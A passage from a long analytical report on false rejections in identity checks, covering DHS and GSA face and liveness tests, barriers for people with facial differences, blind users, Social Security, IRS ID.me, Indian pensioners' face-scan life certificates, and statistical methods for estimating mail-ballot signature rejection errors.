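The 2025 liveness results look better partly because the limit was looser. Face matching was the strongest component in both rounds. Biometric Update's *DHS selfie biometrics evaluation for remote IDV shows range in performance* reported a median false non-match rate of about 0.2% in the first round, and most of the face-matching errors came from software failing to extract the face from the photographed card. After the document tests, Homeland Security advised buyers to choose systems with error rates below 10%, and NIST adopted the advice in its identity guidelines. A document check that barely met that standard could by itself account for nearly all of Marmot's false rejections.

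SAIC, the contractor that runs Homeland Security's test laboratory, reports in *A ‘Real’ Look at Evaluating Biometric and Identity Systems for Remote Identity* (2026) that the department evaluated 3,024 combinations of components as whole systems. The median combination accepted 46% of genuine users, and fewer than 1% met the targets for both security and ease of use. The department probably calculated most of these rates from separate tests of the components, because 3,024 equals 12 × 12 × 21 and the first round included 12 document checks, 12 working face matchers and 21 liveness checks. Many of the combinations contain a component that no sensible vendor would choose, so GSA's median product, which accepted about 85%, is a better guide to what is on sale. SAIC also has a reason to stress the lower figure, because it sells testing services.

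### Age, light and the liveness check

Active liveness checks showed the clearest difference by age in any of these tests. In the first round, with about 660 volunteers, the active systems wrongly rejected 9% of people aged 18 to 45 and 20% of those aged 46 and older. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* reported that older users had significantly more false rejections in 10 of the 12 combinations of system and phone, while gender, race and skin tone made no consistent difference. Paravision writes that Homeland Security again found higher error rates among older users for some active systems in 2025. Paravision entered the leading passive system, so it benefits when active ones perform poorly, but its account agrees with the earlier results. Age had much less effect on face matching. People over 60 had more failures with some combinations when they took the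 selfie unsupervised, but volunteers aged 31 to 45 had the highest median error rate in the comparison itself.

GSA's result is reasonable evidence that, among people who finished, the five products did not have an age gap as large as the one in the active liveness checks. If people over 50 had been a quarter of the volunteers and a product had rejected 20% of them and 9% of everyone else, their rejection rate would have been about 8.3 points above the overall rate. That is outside the bounds of all five vendors, though only just for Badger and Hedgehog. The study may not have found such a gap because the products used passive checks, or because the older people who had the most trouble gave up before the end.

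Passive checks are sensitive to how the user takes the picture. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine commercial passive checks on selfies from 634 volunteers and three models of phone. The vendors had set their software to reject about 1% of genuine users. When staff guided the volunteers in office lighting, seven of the nine products rejected fewer than 3% of genuine users on every phone. When volunteers followed on-screen instructions by themselves, four did, and in near darkness only one did. One product rejected nobody in office light but 66% of genuine users in low light on an iPhone.

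The tables in that study break errors down by product, phone and lighting, not by age. Its findings are still relevant to older users, because anyone who needs help taking a good selfie loses that help when the check moves from an office to the home. A test with staff on hand will underestimate the difficulties these people have. GSA's volunteers worked alone, which is one of the study's main strengths.

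### What the code names cost, and the missing final report

GSA's publicly funded study found that one commercial identity check, Hedgehog, rejected more than half of its genuine users, but the public cannot find out which company makes it. Nextgov/FCW's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification tech* (2024) reported that GSA's 2023 privacy assessment for the study lists TransUnion, Socure, Jumio, LexisNexis, Incode and red violet. Biometric Update noted that one of the six seems to have dropped out. Hedgehog's maker is probably one of these six companies, which leaves the other five under undeserved suspicion. A state unemployment office that uses one of the six cannot tell whether it bought Marmot or Hedgehog, and a claimant it turns away cannot cite the study in an appeal.

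Homeland Security also withholds vendors' names but lets vendors identify themselves. Paravision, Idemia, ID R&D and HyperVerge did so after the first round, and Shufti did after the 2025 matching test, which it had passed by a wide margin. The vendor whose active liveness check wrongly rejected 58.6% of users on one phone has less reason to identify itself. Anonymity may persuade companies to submit software they would otherwise withhold. That argument is weaker for GSA, which had bought the products. NIST also attracts hundreds of algorithms even though it publishes every developer's name.

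GSA first described the study in April 2022 and intended to publish in 2023, according to Government Executive (2023), but the paper by Fatima and colleagues came out as a preliminary report in September 2024 and then in the proceedings of a biometrics conference. GSA promised to publish the final findings on its website in fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025. In *Equity Study reaches 4000 participants*, GSA had said the analysis would cover which step caused the most false rejections, whether any step worked worse for particular groups, and whether people with newer or more expensive phones did better. No final report appears to have followed, and in 2026 both SAIC and Howard and colleagues were still citing the 2024 paper.

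GSA had told FedScoop that it would not use face recognition or liveness checks for government benefits until "rigorous review" made it confident that it could do so without harming vulnerable people. But by September 2024 it was adding face matching to Login.gov, and a spokesperson defended the choice of vendor by pointing to its algorithm's high rank in NIST's tests. GSA's own study had just shown why that ranking is weak reassurance. Biometric Update reported that in early 2025 the official in charge of Login.gov planned to speed up the work.

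GSA may still be able to publish this study's false rejection rates by step and by narrower age band. If its platform recorded where people stopped, it could also publish how many gave up during each vendor's check. However, its retention rules require it to destroy certain research records from the study in 2029 and 2030, six years after the end of the fiscal years in which it collected them.

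## Face checks that shut out people with facial differences, blind people and pensioners

NIST's photographs are not labelled for disability, and GSA did not ask its volunteers about it. The evidence on how face checks affect disabled people therefore comes mainly from disabled people's own accounts. *Facial Recognition and the Facial Difference Community* reports a 2024 survey by Face Equality International, an alliance of groups for people with scars, birthmarks, facial paralysis and other facial differences. The survey received 60 responses from eight countries, mostly from Britain and the United States.

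### Where a face check can fail

A face check can refuse somebody at four points. The software must first find a face in the picture. The picture must then meet quality rules, such as open eyes and a level head. Next comes a liveness check, and finally the software compares the face with the reference sample. Respondents described refusals that seem to have happened at each step, although they seldom received a reason.

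| Step | What a respondent described | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a face | A video filter reported that it saw no face | Training the software on a wider range of faces |
| Picture quality | Passport photo booths read a smaller eye as closed | A staff member who can waive the rule |
| Liveness check | A bank's app "would not approve that I was human" | Another way to show that a person is present |
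| Match | A telehealth company could not match a face to the photo on an identity document | A newer photograph, or comparison by a person |

Someone who cannot get a passport photograph accepted under the quality rules may have no reference sample for any later check. One respondent wrote that identity pictures "often get refused".

Among respondents who had used passport e-gates, 12% said the gates had never worked for them and 27% said they always did. For banking and similar secure apps, the shares were 14% and 21%. These figures reflect self-reported experiences rather than measured error rates. People who have had trouble are more likely to answer such a survey, and Face Equality International does not claim that its respondents are representative. It also did not survey people without facial differences, many of whom have had e-gates fail for them too. The groups were small, and the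 banking percentages would fit a group of 28 users, in which 14% is four people.

The survey shows that the same face can pass one system and fail another. One respondent could use banking apps that relied on Face ID, Apple's system for unlocking a phone, but could not register with a bank that used its own face recognition, and so could not make transfers. Face ID compares the user with a face recorded earlier on the same phone, which is easier than matching a selfie to an old identity photograph. This may be why phones did fairly well in the survey, with 62% of users reporting that face unlocking usually or always worked.

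One respondent could not complete a British criminal-records check for a job because two identity apps did not accept the respondent's face as real. Another could not get back into a bank account until the bank asked its head office to switch off face recognition. People who rated their facial difference as barely noticeable also reported problems, so staff cannot tell from a customer's appearance who will need help.

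### Tremor and faces that move little

Fifty-eight percent of respondents said their condition affected how their face moved or showed emotion. Face Equality International noticed that bad experiences might be more common in this group and suggested liveness checks as a possible cause, but thought it had too little data to draw a conclusion.

Somebody with Moebius syndrome, which paralyses muscles of the face, may be unable to blink or smile for an active check. Parkinson's disease often stiffens the face as well as causing tremor. A choice of tasks would help some of these people, since a person who cannot blink on command may still be able to turn their head. A passive check requires no movement, but it needs a clear picture, which a shaking hand or head can blur.

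According to *The Faces Age Verification Cannot Read*, a newsletter article about online age checks, liveness software treats the motion blur caused by Parkinson's and similar conditions as attempted fraud. The article offers no data for this. In the Homeland Security tests, active checks wrongly rejected people aged 46 and over about twice as often as younger adults. This is consistent with the claim, but most people in their fifties have no tremor, and slower reactions or confusing instructions could produce the same gap. A fair test would compare people with a diagnosed tremor to people of the same age without one, once with the phone in the hand and once with it on a stand. If the stand removed the difference, the cause would be camera shake, and a cheap stand would fix it.

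The article's point about fallbacks needs less evidence, because a person who cannot hold a phone steady for a selfie will probably also struggle to photograph an identity card, the usual alternative.

### Blind people and the selfie

Oommen and Sharma (2026), in *Essential, Yet Overlooked*, studied how blind people and people with low vision prove their identity to American government services. They held hour-long interviews by video call and analysed 219 Reddit posts. They give the number of interviewees as 16 in some places and 13 in others. Their participant list has 16 people, 11 of them totally blind and five with some light perception.

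The researchers asked people about past experiences and did not watch anyone attempt a check, so the study cannot give a failure rate or show how long a task took or which step most people failed. A summary table lists login problems for all 13 interviewees, yet two of the 16 people on the participant list reported no difficulties and a third knew of them only from others. The Reddit posts add little about blindness. Most concern fraud, logins and delays that affect sighted people too, and only four fall under problems with screen readers (software that reads a page aloud) or visual puzzles.

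The interviews are still the best available description of what goes wrong. Several of the failures came before any face comparison:

- Photographing an identity card requires the user to line it up in a frame. One participant lost access to a Social Security account because every picture failed the automatic quality check, and the site gave no explanation that a screen reader could convey.
- Fetching a one-time code from an email meant leaving the page. On returning, one participant had to enter everything again and the site sent a new code.
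- One participant had to switch off the screen reader to find a signature box, sign without knowing where the line fell, and then switch it on again.
- Another submitted a login every month without hearing any message that it had worked.

Some participants found ways round these obstacles. One photographed his card at elbow height to steady the camera, then used text-recognition software to check that he had captured the right side. A newly blind 80-year-old is unlikely to have the skill and equipment to do this.

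One participant compared two face checks. He could use Face ID alone because it guides the user into position with sounds and vibrations. The selfie check from ID.me, an American identity company, relied on visual cues, so he needed a sighted helper. Oommen and Sharma conclude that accessibility depends on how a company builds a face check, not on the use of faces as such. This is reasonable, but it rests on one man's account, and Face ID does not have to read an identity card. Spoken directions such as "move the phone left" are not technically difficult, and they would also help sighted people with poor hand control.

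The researchers also argue that an inaccessible check makes blind people less secure. People who cannot complete it usually need the benefit too much to give up, so they hand their phone to a friend, let a volunteer see their documents or read their Social Security number aloud. Each workaround gives somebody else the information the check is meant to protect. A fraud team that counts only blocked impostors will miss this risk.

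### Social Security's changes in 2025

Under pressure from the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, the Social Security Administration announced early in 2025 that it would stop verifying identity by phone for many services. People would have to visit an office or verify themselves online by uploading documents and matching a selfie. The agency was cutting staff and closing offices at the same time. After objections from disability groups, members of Congress and AARP, the organisation for older Americans, it exempted applications for disability benefits, Supplemental Security Income and Medicare from the office visit, according to Oommen and Sharma.

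Several of the blind interviewees relied most on the phone. Removing that option would have sent people who failed the online check to an office that many could not easily reach. Oommen and Sharma cite an estimate by the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a research group, that in 35 states more than a tenth of older people would have to travel over 45 miles. About eight million older Americans have a condition that makes travel difficult.

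An office visit did not always solve the problem either. One participant described a check-in terminal with no braille or raised buttons. She had to bring a friend to read the screen and say her Social Security number aloud in the waiting area. The terminal had an option for blind users, but choosing it changed nothing.

The agency had a reason to act, because criminals can now imitate voices cheaply. One interviewee feared that voice checks, the easiest for blind people to use, were becoming the most vulnerable to fraud. But phone fraud is as much a reason to improve phone checks, for example by calling back a number already on file, as to end them. Oommen and Sharma found no sign that the agency had assessed the effect on disabled people before moving its users to face recognition and document uploads in 2021.

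### ID.me and the tax service

Since June 2021, taxpayers have needed ID.me to reach the more sensitive online services of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), including their own accounts. The main public examination of this arrangement is *Taxpayer Identity Verification* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

In May 2022 Charles Rettig, then the IRS commissioner, told a Senate committee that about 70% of users overall got through ID.me, against about 40% under the earlier system, which tested what people knew about their own records. The IRS told GAO that the new system was meant to reach people with little or no credit history, who had often failed to prove their identity before. The change probably let in more genuine taxpayers overall, including many recent immigrants, but it created a new obstacle for people who cannot take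 a selfie.

The remaining 30% combines impostors, people who gave up and genuine users whom the system refused, so it is not a false rejection rate. ID.me also reports to the IRS a "true pass rate" that excludes suspected fraudsters and anyone who abandons the process. Suppose that, of 1,000 people who start, 700 pass, 50 fail a step and stop, 200 abandon the process and ID.me flags 50 as probable fraudsters. The true pass rate would be 700 out of 750, or 93%, although only 70% of those who started passed. The rate does not fall when a blind taxpayer gives up on the selfie or when ID.me mistakes a genuine taxpayer for a fraudster.

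ID.me gives the IRS more useful figures, including how many people abandoned the document upload, failed the document check or abandoned the selfie, and whether they used the self-service route or a video call. GAO received monthly and annual performance reports and judged the data reliable for its purposes, but published none of these counts. It mentions no breakdown by age or disability in its description of the reports. ID.me told GAO that its own data had led it to give extra help to residents of Puerto Rico and to people with poor internet access in the Mississippi Delta, so the company can use its data to identify groups that are struggling.

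The IRS had little information to give GAO. It could not show that it had set measurable goals for the programme, evaluated the results or established a procedure for getting the figures to the officials who needed them. Without goals, it has no benchmark for judging whether a drop-out rate is too high. The contract did not require a performance plan, and the IRS pays only for people whom ID.me verifies. The company therefore earns more by getting more users through, but presumably profits less from a long video call than from a quick selfie.

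The IRS accepted all four of GAO's recommendations. By June 2026 it had carried out one, adding ID.me's software to its inventory of AI systems, according to GAO. It had also drafted goals, which it planned to adopt by July, and planned to start regular evaluations by October. Nextgov's *IRS isn’t sufficiently checking the performance of its identity proofing vendor* (2025) reported that the government-run alternative the IRS had promised after a backlash in 2022 had still not arrived. The obvious candidate was Login.gov. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA, 2025), which audits the IRS, reviewed the preparations and found that the security controls, including rules for recording what users did, still needed work.

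An error figure exists for a different IRS system, the filters that flag tax returns for possible identity theft. TIGTA (2026) reports that the filters flagged about 7.5 million returns over 2024 and 2025, and that 52% of those flagged in the 2024 processing year were legitimate, down from 55% the year before. The share of all legitimate returns that were flagged must be far lower. These figures don't measure the accuracy of face matching, but the filters can lead honest people to the face check, because the IRS's online service for verifying identities and returns is among those that require ID.me. People with legitimate returns who could not complete a selfie had to verify their identity another way.

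The figure also shows that the IRS can later find out which of its suspicions were wrong, and that an auditor can publish the result. GAO's report contains no equivalent figure for the face check.

### Pensioners in India

Indian pensioners must regularly prove that they are still alive, and they increasingly do so with a face scan. In the scheme that covers 8.2 million retired employees, a digital life certificate lasts 12 months, and payments can stop from the next cycle if the pensioner does not renew it, according to Business Today's *82 lakh EPS 95 pensioners* (2026). The pensioner, or a relative holding the phone, enters the pensioner's number in Aadhaar, the national identity system, and scans the pensioner's face with the camera. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) compares the scan with the data it holds and confirms or rejects the match.

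The liveness check matters more for pensions than for almost any other use, because a false acceptance could allow payments to continue after a pensioner has died. The reference photograph can also be old. UIDAI issued the first Aadhaar numbers in 2010, so a pensioner who has never updated the photograph may be matched against an image from 16 years ago.

IANS's *Govt records 25.8 pc rise in digital life certificates* (2026) reported that pensioners obtained 19.4 million certificates between April and November 2026, 14.9 million of them by face scan. That share, 77%, was up from 60% a year earlier, which suggests that the method works for many older people. A face scan needs no fingerprint reader, and a helper can hold the phone, which removes much of the difficulty for somebody with a tremor or poor sight. But the count includes only successes, so it leaves out failed attempts and pensioners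 who gave up. It therefore cannot give a failure rate for any age group, including people over 80.

Counts of rejected certificates can include failures unrelated to face matching. Punjabi Jagran's *ਪੈਨਸ਼ਨਰਾਂ ਲਈ ਵੱਡੀ ਤੇ ਜ਼ਰੂਰੀ ਖ਼ਬਰ* (2026) described a district in which about 6,000 pensioners needed certificates. After a month and a half, 1,856 had them and 346 had been rejected, mainly because of changed bank codes and incomplete details. A pensioner rejected over a bank code loses money just as one rejected by a face check does, but better face recognition would not help.

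India's national auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG), tried to examine the error records behind Aadhaar. Its report, *Functioning of Unique Identification Authority of India* (2021), covered 2014 to 2019, with some figures up to March 2021. UIDAI generally supplied what the auditors requested but delayed or withheld several sets of records, including details of authentications. It told the auditors it had not analysed the reasons for failures because it did not receive data on where they happened.

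UIDAI claimed that the success rate for fingerprint checks had risen from 70–72% in 2016–17 to 74–76% in 2019–20. The auditors received no basis for either figure. Even if they are correct, a rate per attempt does not reveal how many people the system shut out:

| | Everyone gets through | Some never do |
|---|---|---|
| People who succeed | 100 | 90 |
| People who never succeed | 0 | 10 |
| Failed attempts | 33 | 30 |
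| Success rate per attempt | 75% | 75% |

In the first case, 33 people needed a second try, while in the second, ten people failed three times each and went without. If an authority reports only the failure rate per attempt, readers can't tell which of these happened.

According to the audit, enrolment staff could accept a poor-quality reference sample after four failed attempts to capture a person's biometrics, so that the person would not go without a number. The rule was humane, but it led to failed checks later. UIDAI then charged people who chose to update their biometrics. The auditors objected because UIDAI could not say why checks failed and residents were not to blame for the poor samples. CAG concluded that poor biometrics cause authentication errors and that UIDAI takes no responsibility for them.

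These findings mostly concern fingerprints. Face checks were still on trial at the time, and the auditors warned that nobody had tested the newer methods on a large scale. Millions of pensioners have since used them, which shows that the system can handle the volume but not whether the very old fail more often.

### Fallbacks and appeals

Each of these services offers another way to prove identity, but the people who need it most may not be able to use it.

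| Service | Other routes | Who may still be stuck |
|---|---|---|
| Passport e-gates | A border officer | Few people, though some dread the questions about their face |
| IRS online accounts | Video call with an ID.me agent, without a selfie; IRS office; phone | For the video call, people without a camera, a good connection or valid photo identification |
| Social Security after the 2025 changes | Office visit; phone for some applications | People who cannot travel, or who need a helper at the terminal |
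| Indian life certificates | Fingerprint or iris scan; for many pensioners, a paper certificate | People with worn fingerprints and no iris scanner nearby; people who cannot leave home |

The video call is probably the most useful of these for blind people, because the agent can tell the caller where to hold the card. One of the blind interviewees had verified an account alone this way with a private company, but found no such option at Social Security or Login.gov and could not get past the document upload there. ID.me has offered taxpayers a call without a selfie since 2022, and described human alternatives as a core part of its service in Biometric Update's *GAO finds major gaps in IRS biometric ID verification program oversight*. A blind person may therefore be able to prove their identity to the tax agency but not to the agency that pays their disability benefit.

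Fingerprints suit many blind people, and two of the interviewees preferred them. They suit Indian pensioners less well, because fingerprints change with age and manual work. Any agency that relies on one physical trait will exclude some people, which is why the interviewees asked for several equally valid ways to prove their identity. An alternative only works if it does not require the ability that the person lacked in the first check.

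The video call also does not work as an appeal, because it starts a new check without examining the earlier refusal. The user does not learn which step failed, and nobody has to decide whether the software was wrong. An appeal would give the reason for the refusal, let a person review it, and correct the cause, for instance by replacing an outdated photograph or exempting the user from the blink test. It should not require the user to disclose their medical history. The telehealth customer in the Face Equality International survey could only file a support ticket, and gave up.

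Appeals would also give an agency evidence of false rejections. When a taxpayer fails the selfie and then passes a video call, the first refusal was almost certainly false, just as a cured ballot shows that a signature reviewer was mistaken. ID.me's reports already record which route users took and which steps they failed. If the IRS linked these records for each person, it would have a minimum figure for false rejections without running a test, though the figure would miss everyone who never tried again.

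India has the strongest legal protection of the countries discussed here. In 2018 its Supreme Court ruled that nobody who deserves a benefit should lose it because authentication failed, and that officials should accept other proof of identity. The ruling helps pensioners who know about it and can reach an official willing to apply it. Complaints sent to UIDAI should contain evidence of whether officials do this, but the national auditor asked for them, among other records, and could not get them.

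## How outsiders can measure errors without the vendor

India's national auditor had legal powers to demand records and still could not find out why identity checks failed. Researchers, reporters and campaigners, who usually lack such powers, have five main sources of evidence, each with a gap that the others may help fill.

| Route | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public decision records | How often an office rejected each group that its files identify | Whether the rejected people were genuine, and who or what made the mistake |
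| Staged or paired samples | False rejections, because the tester knows where each sample came from | The rate in a live office with other thresholds, reviewers and reference samples |
| Purchased access | False rejections by the real product | The rate at the settings another customer chose |
| Court disclosure | Settings, internal tests and staff procedures | Anything that nobody recorded or no party requested |
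| Complaints | Which step fails, and for whom | A rate, because people who give up seldom complain |

Public records vary greatly in quality. In 2020, lawyers challenging Ohio's signature checks asked all 88 county election boards for records, including figures on rejected ballots and rejected postal ballot applications. Seventy-six boards gave substantive replies, according to the League of Women Voters of Ohio's *Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2020). Some had no figures and others sent PDFs hundreds of pages long. Alex Street, a political scientist working for the plaintiffs, could analyse only the few counties that supplied usable spreadsheets. CBS News reported that counties also said they did not track how many applications they rejected.

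Washington State makes even the identities of challenged voters public, according to *Understanding Trends in Challenged and Rejected Mailed Ballots*, a conference presentation, so outsiders could measure errors without a vendor's permission. A patients' group could ask members with Parkinson's disease to vote as usual, then look up what the county did with each ballot. The members know that they signed, so every mismatch challenge would be a false rejection. Unlike the state, the group would also know who has the illness. Volunteers might sign more carefully than usual, so the measured error rate would probably be a little too low.

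Staged samples give a tester more control, but error rates depend heavily on the setting, as shown by the very high rejection rates among the volunteers recruited by Herndon and colleagues. A staged test is therefore a better guide to differences between groups than to the rate a voter will face. An ACLU official told VentureBeat that mistakes are more common with short names, so a tester comparing groups should match the length of their names.

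### Cures give a minimum error rate

When a county challenges a signature and the voter then confirms it, the challenge was almost certainly a false rejection. This gives a range for the false rejection rate at the challenge stage, even though nobody knows who signed the other ballots:

lowest rate = cured mismatch challenges ÷ all ballots

highest rate ≈ all mismatch challenges ÷ all ballots

Suppose a county receives 100,000 ballots and challenges 1,000 for mismatched signatures, and 600 of those voters cure their ballots. The share of genuine ballots wrongly challenged is between 0.6% and about 1%.

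Analysts have to exclude missing signatures first, because a voter who later signs an unsigned envelope has not shown that anyone misjudged a signature. They also can't assume that missing signatures make up a fixed share of rejections. In Franklin County, Ohio, mismatches made up 67% of the applications rejected for signature problems in the 2016 general election and 29% in the 2020 primary.

National figures mix the two problems with others. According to the EAC's *2024 EAVS Report* (2025), more than 585,000 postal ballots entered the cure process in 2024 and voters cured more than half, but that total is not limited to mismatches. Ballotpedia's *Nationwide mail ballot rejection rate was 1.2% in 2024* attributes 40.7% of final rejections to mismatched signatures and 18.1% to "other" reasons, which include ballots recorded only under "all signature issues". Mismatches could therefore account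 for anywhere from 40.7% to 58.8% of rejections.

An analyst can sometimes get a minimum error rate from mixed figures by assuming the worst case. The University of Washington's *Vote-by-Mail Challenges & Cures in Washington State* (2026) counts 373,868 signature challenges among nearly 24 million ballots. About a quarter were for missing signatures, and about 58% of the challenged ballots, roughly 217,000, eventually counted. Even if every missing signature was fixed, about 123,000 of the counted ballots must have been challenged for a mismatch. The false rejection rate is therefore at least about 0.5% and at most about 1.2%. Some of these ballots counted because a colleague overruled the first reviewer, which is weaker evidence of an error than the voter's own confirmation.

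The minimum error rate implied by cured ballots depends on how much time voters have to respond. Ohio postponed its March 2020 primary at the last moment, which gave some people several extra weeks. In Summit County, 86% of voters whose ballots the county rejected for mismatches in early or mid-March cured them, compared with 43% of those rejected from mid to late April. Signatures presumably did not get worse between March and April. The early and late voters may have differed in other ways, but a low cure rate is poor evidence that the rejections were correct.

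Counting only cured rejections can also reverse a comparison between groups. Suppose a county falsely rejects 1% of the signatures in each of two groups, and 60% of the rejected voters in the first group cure the rejection but only 45% in the second do. The minimums are 0.6% and 0.45%, so the group that has more trouble curing appears to have been treated better. InvestigateWest's *Latino voters have higher than average ballot signature rejection rates* also found that Latino voters in Washington have lower cure rates, so their minimum understates false rejections more than other voters' does.

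Contacting a random sample of the voters who did not cure their ballots would narrow the range. In the county with 1,000 challenges, suppose researchers contact 100 of the 400 uncured voters. Fifty reply, and 40 of those confirm that they signed. Ignoring sampling error, 40% of the uncured ballots were genuine if none of the 50 who did not reply had signed, and 90% were if all of them had. The false rejection rate is then between 0.76% and 0.96%. This works only if a fair number reply. When Votebeat and its partner wrote to rejected voters in Maricopa County, 15 of 1,798 replied.

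Sweeney and Visnaw, in *Measuring Mistakes*, used similar reasoning to study voter rolls. Ohio announced in 2024 that it would remove 158,857 registrations. At least 1% of those voters had to take action to stay registered, which gave the researchers a minimum error rate without access to the state's reasons for flagging any particular voter.

### How many rejected signatures are genuine

Street's report for the Ohio lawsuit estimated that 97% of the absentee ballots rejected for mismatched signatures were genuine. It used Bayes' theorem, which calculates how likely a cause is after an event has happened. Here the event is a rejection, and the cause is either an invalid signature or a reviewer's mistake:

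share invalid = (*d* × *v*) ÷ [(*d* × *v*) + *f* × (1 − *v*)]

The letter *v* is the share of all ballots with an invalid signature, *d* is the share of those that reviewers reject, and *f* is the false rejection rate. Street set them as follows:

- *f* = 7.05% and *d* = 99.51%, from a 2001 laboratory test of professional document examiners. Untrained people in the same test falsely rejected 26.1%.
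- *v* = 0.225%, the sum of two guesses. Street assumed that voters sign the wrong envelope about as often as they forget to sign, roughly 0.2%, and added 0.025% for fraud.

The formula gives 3.08% of the rejected ballots as invalid and 97% as genuine. Street also put this as 32 valid ballots rejected for each invalid one. The right figure is 31, because his calculation includes the invalid ballot.

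Street chose numbers that he thought favoured signature checking. His fraud figure comes from an estimate of double voting, which is far more common than proven absentee fraud and which signature checks would not catch anyway. Untrained reviewers with little time should also make more errors than professionals. For these reasons, his overall estimate looks cautious.

Together, the assumptions imply that officials rejected 7.26% of ballots, but Ohio's own figures contradict this. In the 2016 and 2018 general elections, Ohio ultimately rejected 577 ballots for signature problems, or 0.027%. That count omits ballots that voters cured, or corrected, after an initial rejection. But even if voters had cured 86% of the initial rejections, officials would have initially rejected only about 0.19%. Street's figures imply a rejection rate of 0.224% for invalid signatures alone.

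The laboratory examiners were looking for skilled imitations, while election workers expect nearly every signature to be genuine and are probably more lenient. Leniency would reduce both false rejections and the share of invalid signatures they catch. Street replied that even cautious officials make mistakes, so most of their rejections would still be wrong. That may be true, but it does not imply the 97% figure.

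An analyst can replace the laboratory's false rejection rate with the share of ballots an office actually rejects. The share of rejected ballots that are genuine is then 1 − (*d* × *v*) ÷ the office's rejection rate. The table still uses Street's 99.51% for *d*.

| Ballots rejected as mismatches | Genuine share if 0.225% of signatures are invalid | Genuine share if 0.05% are invalid |
|---|---|---|
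| 7.26%, implied by Street's assumptions | 97% | 99% |
| 1.2%, Washington's first challenges | 81% | 96% |
| 0.6%, Washington's final rejections in general elections | 63% | 92% |
| 0.2%, close to the highest estimate for Ohio's first rejections | Impossible | 75% |

If reviewers catch fewer invalid signatures than Street assumed, the genuine shares rise. How many people sign for a spouse or child matters more, and nobody has measured that well.

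Herndon and colleagues cite Street's 2024 work for the claim that reviewers are mistaken about more than 80% of the signatures they reject, and use it to estimate that Washington wrongly rejected over 100,000 ballots between 2019 and 2024. The table supports a figure near 80% for first challenges, even with Street's high estimate of invalid signatures. For final rejections, which exclude cured ballots, the 80% figure holds only if no more than about 0.12% of ballots have an invalid signature, which is possible but unproven.

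Street's later article, *Errors and Calibration in Mail Ballot Signature Rejections* (2024), addresses the conflict between laboratory and real-world error rates. It still finds evidence that election workers wrongly reject valid ballots more often than they correctly reject invalid ones. But it also finds signs that they learn from past errors and reject fewer ballots as a result, which a fixed laboratory rate cannot capture.

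Other evidence suggests that most challenged signatures are genuine. For half of Washington's first challenges to be correct, about one ballot in 170 would need to have an invalid signature, nearly three times Street's figure. In *Signed, Sealed, Delivered—Then Discarded*, an Atlantic article reposted by All Voting is Local, former Maricopa County election official Tammy Patrick said she had never dealt with a rejected voter who reported a forgery. This is some evidence because the office contacts the rightful voter, who would know, but it would miss relatives who covered for each other and anyone who did not reply.

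A second opinion from another reviewer is less useful. Washington's state auditors agreed with county decisions in 98.7% of cases, according to American Democracy Minute's *Washington State 2022 Audit of Rejected Mail Ballots Offers Valuable Insights* (2025), but two reviewers using the same outdated reference sample can agree and both be wrong.

The Ohio court never tested the 97% figure. Ideastream Public Media (2020) reported that Judge Michael Watson refused in September 2020 to change the signature rules so close to an election.

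### The records that would separate software from reviewers

The final rejection rate for genuine signatures is the product of three rates: the share that the software flags, the share of those that reviewers reject, and the share that voters do not cure. Outsiders usually see only the product. These three invented offices would publish the same figure:

| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
|---|---|---|---|
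| Software flags | 2% | 10% | 50% |
| Reviewers reject | 10% of those | 2% of those | 0.4% of those |
| Voters do not cure | 50% of those | 50% of those | 50% of those |
| Finally rejected | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Office C's software is nearly useless and its reviewers are lenient or very good. Office A has the reverse problem. Even an outsider who knows the cure rate cannot work out the other two rates from the final figure. An office could solve this by keeping a log with these entries for every signature:

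- the similarity score, or the reason the software gave no score
- the threshold in force at the time
- the software version
- the date and source of the reference sample
- each reviewer's decision, in order, and whether that reviewer had seen the software's result
- the date of any notice to the voter, and the outcome of the cure

Scores would let an analyst calculate how many more signatures the office would have flagged at a higher threshold. The version number would let the analyst check whether false rejections rose after an update. Linking the log to dates of birth would give rates by age. The office could publish totals without releasing any signatures.

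The log would still not show who signed. To check reviewers' accuracy, an office could mix signatures collected in person from staff or volunteers into the ones they review. To learn how much the software's flag influences reviewers, the office could send them a random sample of accepted signatures without marking which ones the software had flagged.

### How many people a test needs

Researchers commonly design a test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (its power) and a 5% chance of reporting a difference that does not exist. For two equal groups with error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the approximate number needed in each is:

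*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Telling a 2% error rate from a 1% error rate takes about 2,300 people in each group, assuming a two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power. The variances at the two rates, 0.0196 and 0.0099, add up to 0.0295. Dividing that by the squared difference between the rates, 0.0001, and multiplying by 7.84, the standard factor for that significance level and power, gives 2,313.

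| Error rates to tell apart | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 2% and 1% | about 2,300 |
| 5% and 1% | about 280 |
| 10% and 1% | about 100 |
| 15% and 10% | about 680 |
| 30% and 10% | about 60 |

The formula is only approximate when the expected number of errors in a group is one or two, as in the third row, but it still shows why disability is hard to study in election records. If one voter in 250 has Parkinson's disease, a county with 200,000 voters has 800 such people. Even if all of them took part, the county could not reliably tell a 2% false rejection rate from 1%. With a much larger comparison group, the test would still need about 1,500 people with the disease by the same formula.

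Small studies can detect large differences. If an identity app rejects 10% of most users and 30% of people with a tremor, 60 volunteers in each group should usually be enough to detect the difference. As with the GSA test, though, finding no significant difference would not show that the app treats both groups equally.

Ten attempts by one volunteer provide less information than single attempts by ten volunteers, because the same hand and face produce similar results each time. If the correlation between one person's attempts is 0.5, 60 people making ten attempts each provide about as much information as 110 people making one each. Repeated attempts are more useful for testing a remedy such as a phone stand, because the analyst can compare each person's results with and without it. Disability groups in several states could also run the same test and pool their results.

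### Legal barriers and rights of access

Trade secrecy is the usual reason for refusing a records request. The US Freedom of Information Act lets federal agencies withhold confidential commercial information, and in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that a company does not have to prove that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. State records laws, which cover county election offices, often have their own exemptions. Herndon and colleagues note that signature software also falls outside federal and state rules for voting systems, so it does not undergo the testing that makes some facts about voting machines public.

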